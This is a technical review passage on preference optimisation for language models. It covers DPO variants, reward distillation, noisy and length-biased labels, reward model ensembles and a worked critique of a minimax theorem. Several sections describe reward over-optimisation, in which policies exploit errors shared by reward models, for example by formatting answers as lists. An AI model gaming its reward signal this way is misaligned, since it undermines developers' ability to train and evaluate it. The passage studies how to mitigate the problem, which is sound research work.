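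Sun and colleagues compared these losses by treating the scores of a large reward model, Nemotron-4-340B-RM, as the true preferences. To get the starting policies, they trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 100,000 responses from another Nemotron model. For each of 120,000 prompts from real users, they sampled several responses from the starting policy and paired the highest-scoring one with another picked at random. They then trained on these pairs and measured how often the reward model scored the trained policy's answer higher than the starting policy's on 1,024 new prompts.

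| Loss | Responses | Source of scores or labels | Win rate, 8B | Win rate, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Offline, 2 per prompt | Judge | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO, Bernoulli KL | Offline, 2 per prompt | Judge | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| RPO, squared | Offline, 2 per prompt | Judge | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| RPO, Bernoulli KL | Offline, 4 per prompt | Judge | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| RPO, squared | Offline, 4 per prompt | Judge | 60.1% | 76.1% |
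| RPO, Bernoulli KL | Online, 4 per prompt | Judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| RPO, squared | Online, 4 per prompt | Judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| RPO, Bernoulli KL | Online, 4 per prompt | Learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| RPO, squared | Online, 4 per prompt | Learned reward model | 57.3% | 52.6% |

The 8B figures are averages of three runs and the 70B figures come from single runs, so gaps of a point or two mean little. However, the squared loss, which is the same as d-DPO's when there are two responses per prompt, trailed DPO by 7 to 10 points even though its targets were the judge's own scores. This counts against the squared loss only for clean data. Every label in the experiment was correct, and the best of several responses usually beats a random one by a clear margin, which are the conditions where an infinite target does the least harm.

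The Bernoulli version came much closer to DPO, perhaps partly because it can turn into DPO. Sun and colleagues tried values of $\eta$ from 1 to 100. DPO raised the 8B model's average score by only 0.22, but an $\eta$ of 30 turns a gap of that size into a target margin of 6.6, which is almost equivalent to a hard label.

The quality of the reward model mattered far more than the loss. When Sun and colleagues replaced the judge with a reward model trained on the preference pairs, most of the gain from online training vanished. The learned model's scores kept rising while the judge's scores fell, which is a clear case of over-optimisation. For the 8B model, plain offline DPO on the same pairs reached 70.5%, against 57.3% for online training with the learned reward model.

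That result is a concern for d-DPO, which also depends on a learned reward model, but Sun and colleagues tested the learned model only online. Online, the policy can learn to produce new responses that the reward model overrates. Offline, the scored responses are fixed, so I expect errors in the scores to do less harm, although these experiments don't confirm this.

When the true judge was available, online responses beat offline ones by about eight points for the Bernoulli version with four responses per prompt. The gap closed when the researchers repeatedly sampled new responses from the latest 70B policy and trained offline again. The win rate rose from 75.9% after one round to 90.3% after three, about the same as the 90.1% from three rounds of online training.

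### Reward scale and the choice of β

Under the squared loss, the log-odds move by the reward margin divided by $\beta$, so doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$. In the example with a margin of 0.8, the first response ends with a probability of 0.77 if $\beta$ is 1 and 0.9998 if $\beta$ is 0.1, so the smaller $\beta$ removes almost all the moderation that distillation was supposed to provide.

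Score margins from a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss have meaningful units, since each corresponds to a probability that one response is preferred to another, but scores from a model trained to predict ratings have no such interpretation. A value of $\beta$ that suits one reward model may therefore be useless for another, and the ranges searched in published work reflect this. Fisch and colleagues searched from 0.01 to 100 and found that the best value changed with the length skew of the data. Sun and colleagues searched from 0.003 to 0.1 for the squared loss.

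Another solution is to standardise the scores. In *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) independently arrived at the same squared loss and called it value-based calibration. They divide each margin by the standard deviation of the scores of all responses sampled for that prompt, so that prompts with widely spread scores don't dominate the loss. They used a KL penalty strength of 0.05, but found that changing it had little effect on the results.

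If all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, their scores differ mainly by noise, and standardising inflates that noise to the size of a real preference because it divides by a small standard deviation. Standardising also needs several responses per prompt. With only two, the standard deviation is half the gap between their scores, so every standardised margin is exactly 2 or −2 and keeps only the reward model's ranking. Mao and colleagues avoided this by sampling 8 responses to each dialogue prompt and 16 to each summarisation prompt.

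Mao and colleagues' comparison with DPO is informative because both methods learned from responses scored by the same reward model. DPO used only the ranking of the responses, while value-based calibration used the scores themselves. With a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and GPT-4 as the judge, value-based calibration's win rate against DPO exceeded its loss rate by 6.5 percentage points on dialogue and 20.9 on summarisation. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to the reward models, which ranked 67.8% of dialogue pairs and 73.3% of summarisation pairs correctly. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks differ in too many other ways for the results to establish it.

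The squared loss beat DPO here but lost to it in the experiments of Sun and colleagues. The preference pairs probably explain much of the difference. Ranking 8 or 16 samples with a fallible reward model produces many near-ties and wrongly ordered pairs, and DPO treats their labels as certain. Mao and colleagues also gave extra weight to the pairs with the largest errors, so the squared loss may not account for all of its advantage over DPO.

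A third group arrived at the same loss in 2024 with an algorithm called REBEL, which Fisch and colleagues describe as the online counterpart of their own regression.

### DRDO: learning scores and labels together

d-DPO discards the labels once the reward model has learned from them. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, propose to use both at once and to do without a reference policy. Their method is called direct reward distillation and policy optimisation (DRDO).

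It starts with a reward model that they call the oracle. Its training combines the Bradley-Terry loss with a term that keeps it able to generate the chosen responses, which is meant to help it judge unfamiliar responses. The policy gets a scoring layer, or reward head, of its own. If $\Delta r$ is the oracle's margin and $\Delta \hat r$ the margin from the policy's head, the loss is

$$\big(\Delta r - \Delta \hat r\big)^2 - \alpha\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\,\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{1-\pi(y_r \mid x)}, \qquad p = \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi(y_r \mid x)\big).$$

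The first term of DRDO's loss resembles d-DPO's loss but affects the policy's text less directly. d-DPO computes the implicit margin from the policy's own probabilities, so matching it changes the text the policy generates. The head in DRDO can match the oracle perfectly whatever text the policy generates, and the scores influence that text only through the layers the head shares with the rest of the network.

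The second term trains the probabilities directly and relies on the labels. It raises the probability of the chosen response, with $\alpha$ setting its strength. For any response of normal length, $\pi(y_r \mid x)$ is so small that the denominator is practically one, so the rejected response matters mainly through $p$, the policy's probability that the chosen response wins, computed from raw likelihoods. The factor $(1-p)^\gamma$ comes from the focal loss, which gives more weight to hard examples.

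Nath and colleagues argue that this factor keeps the policy learning from pairs without a clear winner. With $\gamma = 2$, the weight is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.9 and 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, which supports their point. But the weight rises to 0.81 when $p$ is 0.1, where the policy strongly disagrees with the label. Such disagreement is typical of mislabelled pairs, so the label term has the same weakness as DPO's gradient. Without a reference policy, $p$ also depends on length, since a longer response is nearly always less probable.

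A small ablation suggests that neither term is enough on its own. On 40 prompts with GPT-4o as the judge, the full method beat a version with only the label term in 85% of cases and a version with only the distillation term in 90%. The second result is to be expected if the distillation term barely constrains what the policy writes. Nath and colleagues report large wins over DPO, including on pairs that annotators were unsure about, but they did not test deliberately flipped labels in these comparisons.

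### Does the reward model inherit the errors?

One objection to distillation is that the reward model learns from the same unreliable pairs. Fisch and colleagues concede that the method needs a reliable reward model and that noisy preferences may not yield one. The loss adds a second problem. The Bradley-Terry loss for a reward model is the same function of the margin as the DPO loss, so it also has no finite minimum on pairs with one label each. A reward model that trains for long enough can fit a flipped label with a margin of 10. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy's target is then a change of 100 in a log-ratio, which is finite but too large to offer much protection.

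The moderation therefore has to come from how developers train the reward model, for instance by stopping after one pass through the data. This is easier than regularising a policy directly, because developers can detect an overfitted reward model from its poor accuracy on held-out pairs and discard it before it affects any generated text. They can also use a larger reward model or add cleaner data from elsewhere.

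How much a well-regularised reward model helps with label errors depends on how many similar pairs it can learn from. When there are many, random flips mostly shrink its margins, which has the same effect on the policy as raising $\beta$. The reward model has no more information than DPO does when a single label is the only evidence.

Systematic errors are different. If annotators favour long answers, or if the selection of pairs favours short ones, an accurate reward model will learn this bias, and distillation will pass it on to the policy. Fisch and colleagues nevertheless found that d-DPO outperformed DPO on most of their length-skewed training sets, even though its reward model was trained on the same skewed pairs, so something other than cleaner data must have helped.

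One possible explanation is that explicit reward models generalise better than implicit ones. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds on the same preference data, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two kinds were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the same source. On pairs from other sources, the explicit models were more accurate in more than 90% of comparisons between the two kinds, and the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and at most 7% lower.

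*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. A training step that raises the score of one response therefore raises the scores of its paraphrases too. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, so a step that raises the reward of one response can leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it.

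They prove an extreme version of this for one-token responses, with the internal representations held fixed. A DPO step on one pair then changes only the output weights of that pair's two tokens. Two tokens that never occurred in training keep their old odds relative to each other, so the implicit margin between them stays at zero and the model ranks them no better than chance. An explicit model can still rank them correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones. In an experiment with ordinary training, both kinds of model learned to prefer four phrases of agreement over four phrases of disagreement. On rewordings of these phrases, the explicit models remained perfectly accurate, while the implicit ones ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly.

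Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models identified 99.3% of the correct routes in the test set but could not produce any, so a model can learn to recognise correct responses without learning to write them.

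On more realistic data, with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the picture is less one-sided.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Same source, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| | Other mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
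| | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models do much better than the implicit ones when the wording changes but the subject stays the same. They lose this advantage when the subject changes, and after training on chat the implicit models were ten points better at mathematics and code. A reward model trained on chat may therefore not be reliable for scoring programming tasks. This is often acceptable for distillation, because the pairs that need scores usually come from the same source as the reward model's training data.

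Neither group trained on deliberately corrupted labels, so their results are only indirect evidence about noise. If a model relies more on meaning than on wording, evidence from similar pairs should outweigh a wrong label more easily, and the model should be less likely to memorise that label by associating it with an unusual word. This is a conjecture, though it would fit the results of Fisch and colleagues.

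The advantage also doesn't pass to the policy automatically. After distillation the policy is still an implicit reward model that learns through tokens. It gets better targets for the pairs that the reward model has scored, but its behaviour on other responses still depends on token-level generalisation. The remedy is to score more responses, which needs no new labels. Lin and colleagues tried something similar with a 2-billion-parameter model, which generated new responses in two further rounds of DPO while either an explicit or an implicit reward model chose the preferred ones. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% after ordinary DPO to 13.9% with the explicit model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

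## Building a set of reward models that err in different ways

A policy distilled from one reward model inherits that model's mistakes. Averaging the scores of several reward models can cancel some of these mistakes, but only to the extent that the models err differently.

### How much averaging can remove

Suppose that each of $K$ reward models estimates the margin of a pair with an error of variance $s^2$, and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of $c$. The error of their average then has the variance

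$$s^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{K}\right).$$

Adding members to the ensemble shrinks the second term but not the first. The table shows this effect for a pair with a true margin of 0.8, assuming normally distributed errors with a variance of 1.

| Reward models | Correlation of errors | Error variance of the average | Chance of ranking the pair wrongly | Expected variance between members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
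| 1 | – | 1 | 21% | – |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 4% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 15% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 20% | 0.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a hundred members would still rank the pair wrongly 13% of the time. Making the members less alike is therefore usually more useful than adding more of them.

The last column matters because developers often treat disagreement between members as a measure of uncertainty. At a correlation of 0.9, the members' estimates have a standard deviation of only about 0.3, while their average is typically off by almost 1. An ensemble of highly correlated members therefore looks certain even though it is barely more reliable than a single model.

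### Seeds, samples and starting models

*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods of estimating uncertainty in reward models, describes training each member with a different random seed as the simplest form of ensemble. When a reward model starts from a pretrained language model, the seed typically sets only the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training pairs. Every member can use all the data, without anyone having to guess in advance which errors matter. But all members start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same labels, so they are likely to share any mistake that comes from either.

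Resampling the data changes which labels each member is trained on. In a bootstrap, each member trains on as many pairs as the dataset contains, drawn at random with replacement, so a given pair is missing from about 37% of the members' training sets. With five members, there is a 90% chance that at least one was not trained on a particular flipped label and can score the pair based on the other data. However, each member trains on fewer distinct pairs.

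Random resampling helps only with errors specific to particular pairs. If 30% of the labels in a dataset wrongly favour the longer response, about 30% of the labels in every large random resample will too.

Reward models differ more when each comes from a separate pretraining run, because each then starts with its own representation of language. Few developers can afford to pretrain the same model several times, so using different base models is the practical substitute. These may also differ in architecture and pretraining data, although many language models learn from much the same web text. A weaker base model can make the ensemble's average less accurate, and using different base models does not correct wrong labels in the preference data that all members share.

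### Evidence from online training

The best-known early experiments with reward model ensembles used online training and best-of-n selection, which samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They trained ensembles of five smaller reward models, which differed only in their seed, on the gold model's labels, and repeated the experiments with 25% label noise.

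They then scored responses conservatively, using either the lowest score from any member or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n selection, this practically eliminated over-optimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, it always reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance. These results held with and without the label noise.

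Varying the seed may have been enough because the labels had no systematic bias relative to the standard used to judge the results. The gold model both produced the labels and judged the results, and the added noise was random. Labels from human annotators who all favour long answers would be a harder test.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined shared errors more directly in *Helping or Herding?* They pretrained T5 language models with five different seeds and fine-tuned each with five more, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The tasks were helpful dialogue and two kinds of summarisation. Reward models that were about equally accurate on held-out pairs gave quite different scores to the responses of a newly trained policy. A policy trained to raise its score under one reward model often did not score higher under another, although both reward models were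 trained on the same data.

Ensembles reduced this problem. Those whose members came from different pretraining runs generalised better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models. But some exploitable errors remained because all the members made them. In the dialogue task, for example, policies learned to write more and more of their answers as lists, which every member overrated. No rule for combining scores can detect an error that all the scores share.

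A policy has less opportunity to exploit reward models in offline distillation than in these two studies, so the gains may be smaller than those Coste and colleagues found. Shared errors are still a problem, because they come from the reward models and their data.

### Varying one suspected bias on purpose

Fisch and colleagues built an ensemble of reward models that were meant to differ in how they reward length. From each of their length-skewed training sets, they drew five subsets in which the longer summary was preferred in 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of pairs, and trained one reward model on each. This requires no new labels, because only the mix of pairs changes. They call the policy that learns from these five models e-DPO.

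It does use up data. In the set of 30,000 pairs where the longer summary won 20% of the time, about 6,000 pairs have a longer winner. If no pair appears twice in a subset, that number limits the size of most subsets.

| Share of longer winners in the subset | Largest possible subset |
|---|---|
| 20% | 30,000 pairs |
| 40% | 15,000 pairs |
| 50% | 12,000 pairs |
| 60% | 10,000 pairs |
| 80% | 7,500 pairs |

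The member with the strongest bias towards long summaries therefore learns from at most a quarter of the pairs, and from even fewer if the original data is more skewed.

To find out how the ensemble helped, Fisch and colleagues recorded which reward model's margin was closest to the policy's implicit margin on each training example. When shorter summaries usually won in the training set, the closest model was often one trained mostly on pairs where the longer summary won, and the reverse was true when longer summaries usually won. They suggest that e-DPO succeeds by learning from reward models that don't share the bias of the policy's training data.

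A simpler reason may partly explain why the policy matches the member with the opposite bias. The policy starts with an implicit margin of zero on every pair, so the smallest target margin requires the least change. When the shorter summary is better, a member biased towards long summaries gives it a small margin because the length bias offsets some of the difference in quality, whereas a member biased towards short summaries gives it a large margin because the bias adds to that difference.

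A bias opposite to that of the training data is not always the right one. The oracle reward model that defined the truth in this experiment favoured longer summaries, so moving away from a preference for brevity helped. When the preferred summary was the longer one in more than 60% of the training pairs, moving away from a preference for length was less useful, and distillation from a single reward model did best.

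The design also works only for biases that developers already suspect and can measure in every pair. Length is easy to measure, but measuring flattery would require a reliable way to recognise flattering answers. Varying two biases independently at five levels each would require 25 subsets, many of them small.

Adding a reward model for every conceivable bias doesn't work if the policy must do well under the least favourable model. Fisch and colleagues warn that too few models may include no good approximation of the true reward, while too many may keep the policy almost identical to the reference, because nearly any change will score badly under at least one of them. They recommend the smallest set that contains a reasonable approximation.

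These subsets were designed to counter selection bias, but the same technique could reduce systematic label errors that depend on length. Suppose the longer response is truly better in half of all pairs, and annotators wrongly choose the longer response in 30% of the rest. Then 15% of the labels are wrong, all of them among the 65% of pairs labelled with a longer winner. A subset with only 20% longer winners would have fewer than 5% wrong labels, but it would overrepresent shorter winners, which introduces a selection bias. Changing the mixture would not reduce random flips, because they are equally common in both kinds of pair.

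Fisch and colleagues also tried an ensemble of checkpoints, which are copies of one reward model saved at different points in its training. They report no gain but give no figures. A likely reason for the lack of gain is that the checkpoints make highly correlated errors, since they come from a single training run with the same base model and data.

### Making each member more resistant to wrong labels

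Improving the reward models in an ensemble can help more than adding new ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong et al., 2026) changes how a reward model computes its score. An ordinary scoring layer can combine thousands of internal features with positive or negative weights. The paper's method describes each response by a set of non-negative factors, and the score is a weighted sum of these factors with non-negative weights. Training favours solutions in which most factors and weights are close to zero, and it represents both with probability distributions.

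The idea is that a few strong factors should capture what makes a response good, while weak or accidental associations lose influence. Duan and colleagues compared their model with a single ordinary reward model and an ensemble of them. All were based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained on 40,000 pairs.

| Test data | Ordinary model | Ensemble of ordinary models | Bayesian non-negative model |
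|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (same source as training) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 74.2% |
| HHH-Alignment | 70.3% | 72.2% | 83.6% |
| MT-Bench | 69.1% | 71.1% | 75.2% |
| RewardBench | 64.5% | 65.2% | 72.5% |

The ensemble gained only one or two points over the ordinary model. With ten times as much training data, it scored 67.0% on RewardBench, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%. The choice of base model mattered more than using an ensemble or a Bayesian model. An ordinary reward model built on Gemma 2, a newer base model of similar size, and trained on 40,000 pairs scored 75.7% on RewardBench, higher than the Bayesian model with the older base.

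Duan and colleagues also trained on data with noise rates of 10% to 40%. At 40%, their model improved on the ordinary one by up to 16.7% and performed about as well as an ordinary model trained with 10% to 20% noise. It was also less sensitive to length, although they had not trained it to ignore length. On difficult test pairs, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.488 for the ordinary model and 0.123 for theirs. This is encouraging for systematic errors, but it doesn't show that the model would be robust to labels that consistently favour longer responses.

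A different approach is to leave suspicious labels out. SelectiveRM, which Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, relies on the assumption that similar responses should have similar labels. It works in four steps:

1. A fixed language model turns every prompt and response into a vector, so that similar texts lie close together.
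2. For every combination of a recorded label and a predicted score, the method computes a cost. The cost is high if the two texts are far apart or if the label contradicts the score.
3. It matches labels to predictions at the lowest total cost, but matches only a set share of them. Labels that contradict the scores of similar texts are expensive to match and tend to remain unmatched.
4. The reward model learns from the matched labels only, and the process repeats with its new scores.

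The share of labels to match should be roughly the share that are correct, or 80% if one in five is wrong. Pan and colleagues reduced the mean squared error on clean test data when 20% of the training labels were flipped.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best competing method | SelectiveRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.083 | 0.066 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.120 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.089 | 0.062 | 0.057 |

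The strongest older method for noisy labels also gave most of the improvement over ordinary training. On PKU-SafeRLHF, leaving out labels contributed more to the gain than comparing similar texts did.

These experiments used single responses labelled good or bad, so they don't directly show how the method would work on preference pairs. A response can beat a poor alternative and still be bad, so its label looks wrong when the response is judged alone. This may be why Pan and colleagues used an automatic tool and found that it flagged 39% of samples in HH-RLHF and 48% in Stanford Human Preferences as possibly mislabelled, but only 6% in UltraFeedback, where each response has its own score. For pairs, the method would have to compare the differences between responses.

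SelectiveRM also has trouble with systematic errors. If annotators prefer long answers throughout a dataset, the wrong labels will be consistent with one another, and the filter may keep them and discard the correct exceptions. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that noise that resembles a regular pattern could make the method fail. In an ensemble, if every member filters its data using the same text vectors, all members will tend to discard the same labels, and their remaining errors may become more alike.

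### How good are the uncertainty estimates?

An ensemble's disagreement is useful only if it is larger where the ensemble is more likely to be wrong. *RewardUQ* tests this for four methods: ensembles of small scoring networks, ensembles of lightweight adapters, random deactivation of parts of a DPO-trained model, and a Bayesian version of a linear scoring layer. It uses three preference datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs each and base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

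Each method gives every response a score and a range around it. If the ranges of two responses don't overlap, the prediction of which one wins counts as confident. A good method makes many confident predictions that are right and few that are wrong. The comparison also measures calibration, which is whether responses predicted to win 70% of the time win about that often.

The Bayesian layer had the highest combined score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of scoring networks when trained on UltraFeedback. Performance depended most on the base model's size and earlier training. Methods that kept the base model fixed did much better when it had already learned from millions of other preference pairs how to judge responses. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

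Most methods were reasonably well calibrated, with average gaps below ten percentage points between predicted and actual win rates. Exceptions included the scoring networks on the 32-billion-parameter base model, whose ranges deteriorated sharply. *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out policy training, so its results don't show which method would produce the best policy. They do suggest choosing a strong starting model before spending much effort on the form of the ensemble.

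### Checks before use

The first check is whether the members use a common scale. Suppose three members give the two responses in a pair scores of 5 and 4, 3 and 2, and 1 and 0. The scores for each response vary widely, but every margin is 1. The Bradley-Terry loss allows such offsets because it depends only on margins. *RewardUQ* follows Eisenstein and colleagues in adding a small penalty that keeps scores centred on zero. For distillation, comparing the members' margins is simpler because the offsets cancel.

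Margins can still differ in size between members. If a member gives the response it prefers a margin of 4 on every pair, it implies 98% certainty. If it is right only 80% of the time, the appropriate margin is 1.39, and dividing its scores by about 2.9 corrects this. The division leaves the member's rankings unchanged, but it prevents the member from dominating an average and makes the policy's target more moderate. Developers can find the right divisor for each member by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs.

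Held-out accuracy can be misleading in two ways when developers use it to choose ensemble members. Random label flips shrink the measured differences between members. If 20% of held-out labels are wrong, a true advantage of five points looks like three. Selection bias can reverse the ranking. If the shorter response wins in 80% of held-out pairs, a model that always picks the shorter response scores 80% and one that always picks the longer response scores 20%, though neither measures quality. Removing the least accurate members could therefore remove those that developers added to counter the bias. Developers can get a better measure by computing accuracy separately for pairs with longer and shorter winners, or by using a small balanced set with carefully checked labels.

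The same checked pairs can show whether the members make different mistakes. If two members are each wrong on 25% of pairs and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 6%. If both are wrong on 20%, the correlation between their errors is 0.73, and averaging them will achieve little. Flipped labels would inflate this correlation, because even two perfect members would appear wrong on the same pairs.

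One can test whether disagreement predicts error by sorting held-out pairs by the standard deviation of the members' margins and comparing error rates. Pairs with small average margins tend to have more errors whether or not the members disagree, so the test should compare pairs with similar average margins. If the error rate doesn't rise with disagreement within these groups, disagreement doesn't help predict error beyond what the average margin already does.

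This test will miss errors that all members share unless the held-out pairs expose them, so one also needs pairs in which a suspected bias favours the worse response. In the hard pairs of RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, the worse response is longer and better formatted. The ordinary reward model of Duan and colleagues ranked 76.4% of the easy pairs correctly but only 33.6% of the hard ones, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

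## Training one policy against several reward models

A policy has only one implicit margin on each pair, so when the reward models in an ensemble disagree, developers have to decide which margin the policy should match. They can merge the models' margins into one target before training, or use a loss that selects among them during training.

### Combining three margins

Suppose three reward models score the same pair of responses and favour the chosen one by margins of +3, +0.5 and −1. The table compares the targets that different rules produce from these margins. The last column gives the chosen response's probability at the optimum, assuming that these are the only two responses, the reference policy makes them equally likely and $\beta$ is 1.

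| Rule | Target margin | Probability of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Lowest margin | −1 | 0.27 |
| Mean minus half the standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | −0.82 | 0.31 |
| Margin nearest to the policy's own, starting from 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The ensemble member nearest to the policy changes as the policy's margin changes. The nearest member is the one at −1 when the policy's margin is below −0.25, and the one at +3 when the policy's margin is above 1.75.

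The lowest margin depends on which response the annotator marked. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the same scores would give margins of −3, −0.5 and +1, with −3 the lowest. The rule always uses the margin least favourable to the label, which helps if the label is wrong and hurts if it is right. Subtracting a multiple of the spread has a similar defect. Subtracting a full standard deviation here makes the target fall below zero, where a cautious rule would stop, and the policy learns to favour the response that the members rate lower on average.

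Taking the lowest score for each response separately, as Coste and colleagues did in their online experiments, avoids the dependence on labels. If the three members score the two responses 2 and −1, 0.5 and 0, and 0 and 1, the lowest scores are 0 and −1 and the target is +1. But this brings back the problem of offsets. Adding 5 to both of the third member's scores changes none of its preferences, yet the target rises to 1.5. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) uses a worst-case rule to combine an ensemble of policies instead of reward models.

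### Why averaging ignores disagreement

It might seem that a policy trained on every member's squared loss at once would respond to their disagreement. It doesn't. Let $m_1, \dots, m_K$ be the members' margins on a pair, $\bar m$ their mean and $a$ the policy's implicit margin. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(m_i - a)^2 = (\bar m - a)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(m_i - \bar m)^2.$$

The last term is the variance of the members' margins. It doesn't contain $a$, so it has no effect on the gradient, which is $2(a - \bar m)$. For the three margins above and a policy at zero, the average loss is 3.42, with 0.69 from the distance to the mean and 2.72 from the disagreement. The policy would train the same way if all three members gave a margin of 0.83.

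Under the Bernoulli KL divergence, the policy matches the members' average probability instead of their average margin. The three margins correspond to probabilities of 0.95, 0.62 and 0.27, which average 0.61 and give a target margin of 0.47. Disagreement moderates the target somewhat, because a margin of 3 implies a probability only slightly higher than a margin of 2 does. Still, the policy has the same target for this pair as for one on which every member gives a margin of 0.47.

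### The max-min objective

Fisch and colleagues make the least favourable reward model part of the objective. For a set $\mathcal{S}$ of reward models, they look for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r \in \mathcal{S}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

The difference between the first two terms is the policy's advantage, or how much higher its responses score on average than the reference policy's. Both averages use the same reward model, so offsets between ensemble members cancel. With a single reward model, the objective is the RLHF objective minus a constant.

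The reference policy has no advantage over itself and no divergence from itself, so its value is zero under every reward model. The policy with the highest worst-case value must therefore have a value of at least zero under every model. If the true reward is in the set, that policy is at least as good as the reference under the true reward, even though nobody knows which model is correct.

The minimum is taken after averaging over prompts, so a single reward model is chosen as the least favourable for the whole dataset. This is less pessimistic than choosing the least favourable model separately for each prompt.

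*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) uses a related objective, but searches a class of reward functions, rather than a fixed list, for the one least favourable to the policy. It adds the Bradley-Terry loss on the preference data to the quantity this search minimises. This penalises reward functions that fit the data badly, so the data determine how plausible each one is.

### Theorem 2

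Solving the objective directly would require sampling from the policy throughout training. Theorem 2 of Fisch and colleagues is meant to avoid this. Distilling each reward model $r_i$ separately would give one policy per model, $\pi_i$. According to the theorem, the solution is whichever of these policies has the smallest forward KL divergence from the reference, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_i)$, averaged over prompts. The proof has three steps:

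1. Swap the minimum and the maximum, so that the reward model comes first and the policy is the best response to it.
2. For a fixed reward model $r_i$, the best response is $\pi_i$. Write $r_i$ as $\beta\log(\pi_i/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and substitute it into the objective. The advantage becomes $\beta$ times the sum of the forward and the reverse KL divergence.
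3. The penalty in the objective cancels the reverse divergence. What remains is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_i)$, and the least favourable reward model is the one that makes it smallest.

This is how a forward KL divergence arises from an objective that contains only the reverse one.

### Checking the exchange of minimum and maximum

The first step of the proof, which exchanges the maximum and minimum, is not valid for an ensemble. Fisch and colleagues justify it by saying that the objective is linear in the reward and convex in the policy. "Convex" is only a slip, since the objective is concave in the policy, as the exchange requires. But the usual minimax theorems also require the set of rewards to be convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, and a list of five reward models is not convex in this sense.

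Suppose a prompt has two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, $\beta$ is 1, and two reward models score the responses (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Distilling the first model gives the first response a probability of 0.88. Under that model, the policy has an advantage of 0.76 and a penalty of 0.33, so its value is 0.43. Under the second model, the advantage is −0.76 and the penalty is the same, so the value is −1.09.

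| Policy | Probability of the first response | Value under (1, −1) | Value under (−1, 1) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled from (1, −1) | 0.88 | 0.43 | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| Distilled from (−1, 1) | 0.12 | −1.09 | 0.43 | −1.09 |
| Reference | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem selects one of the two distilled policies, which are equally far from the reference. Either has a worst-case value of −1.09, while keeping the reference policy has a value of 0. Changing the second model's scores to (−0.9, 0.9) breaks the tie. The theorem then selects the policy distilled from that model, which is closer to the reference, but its worst-case value is still −1.00.

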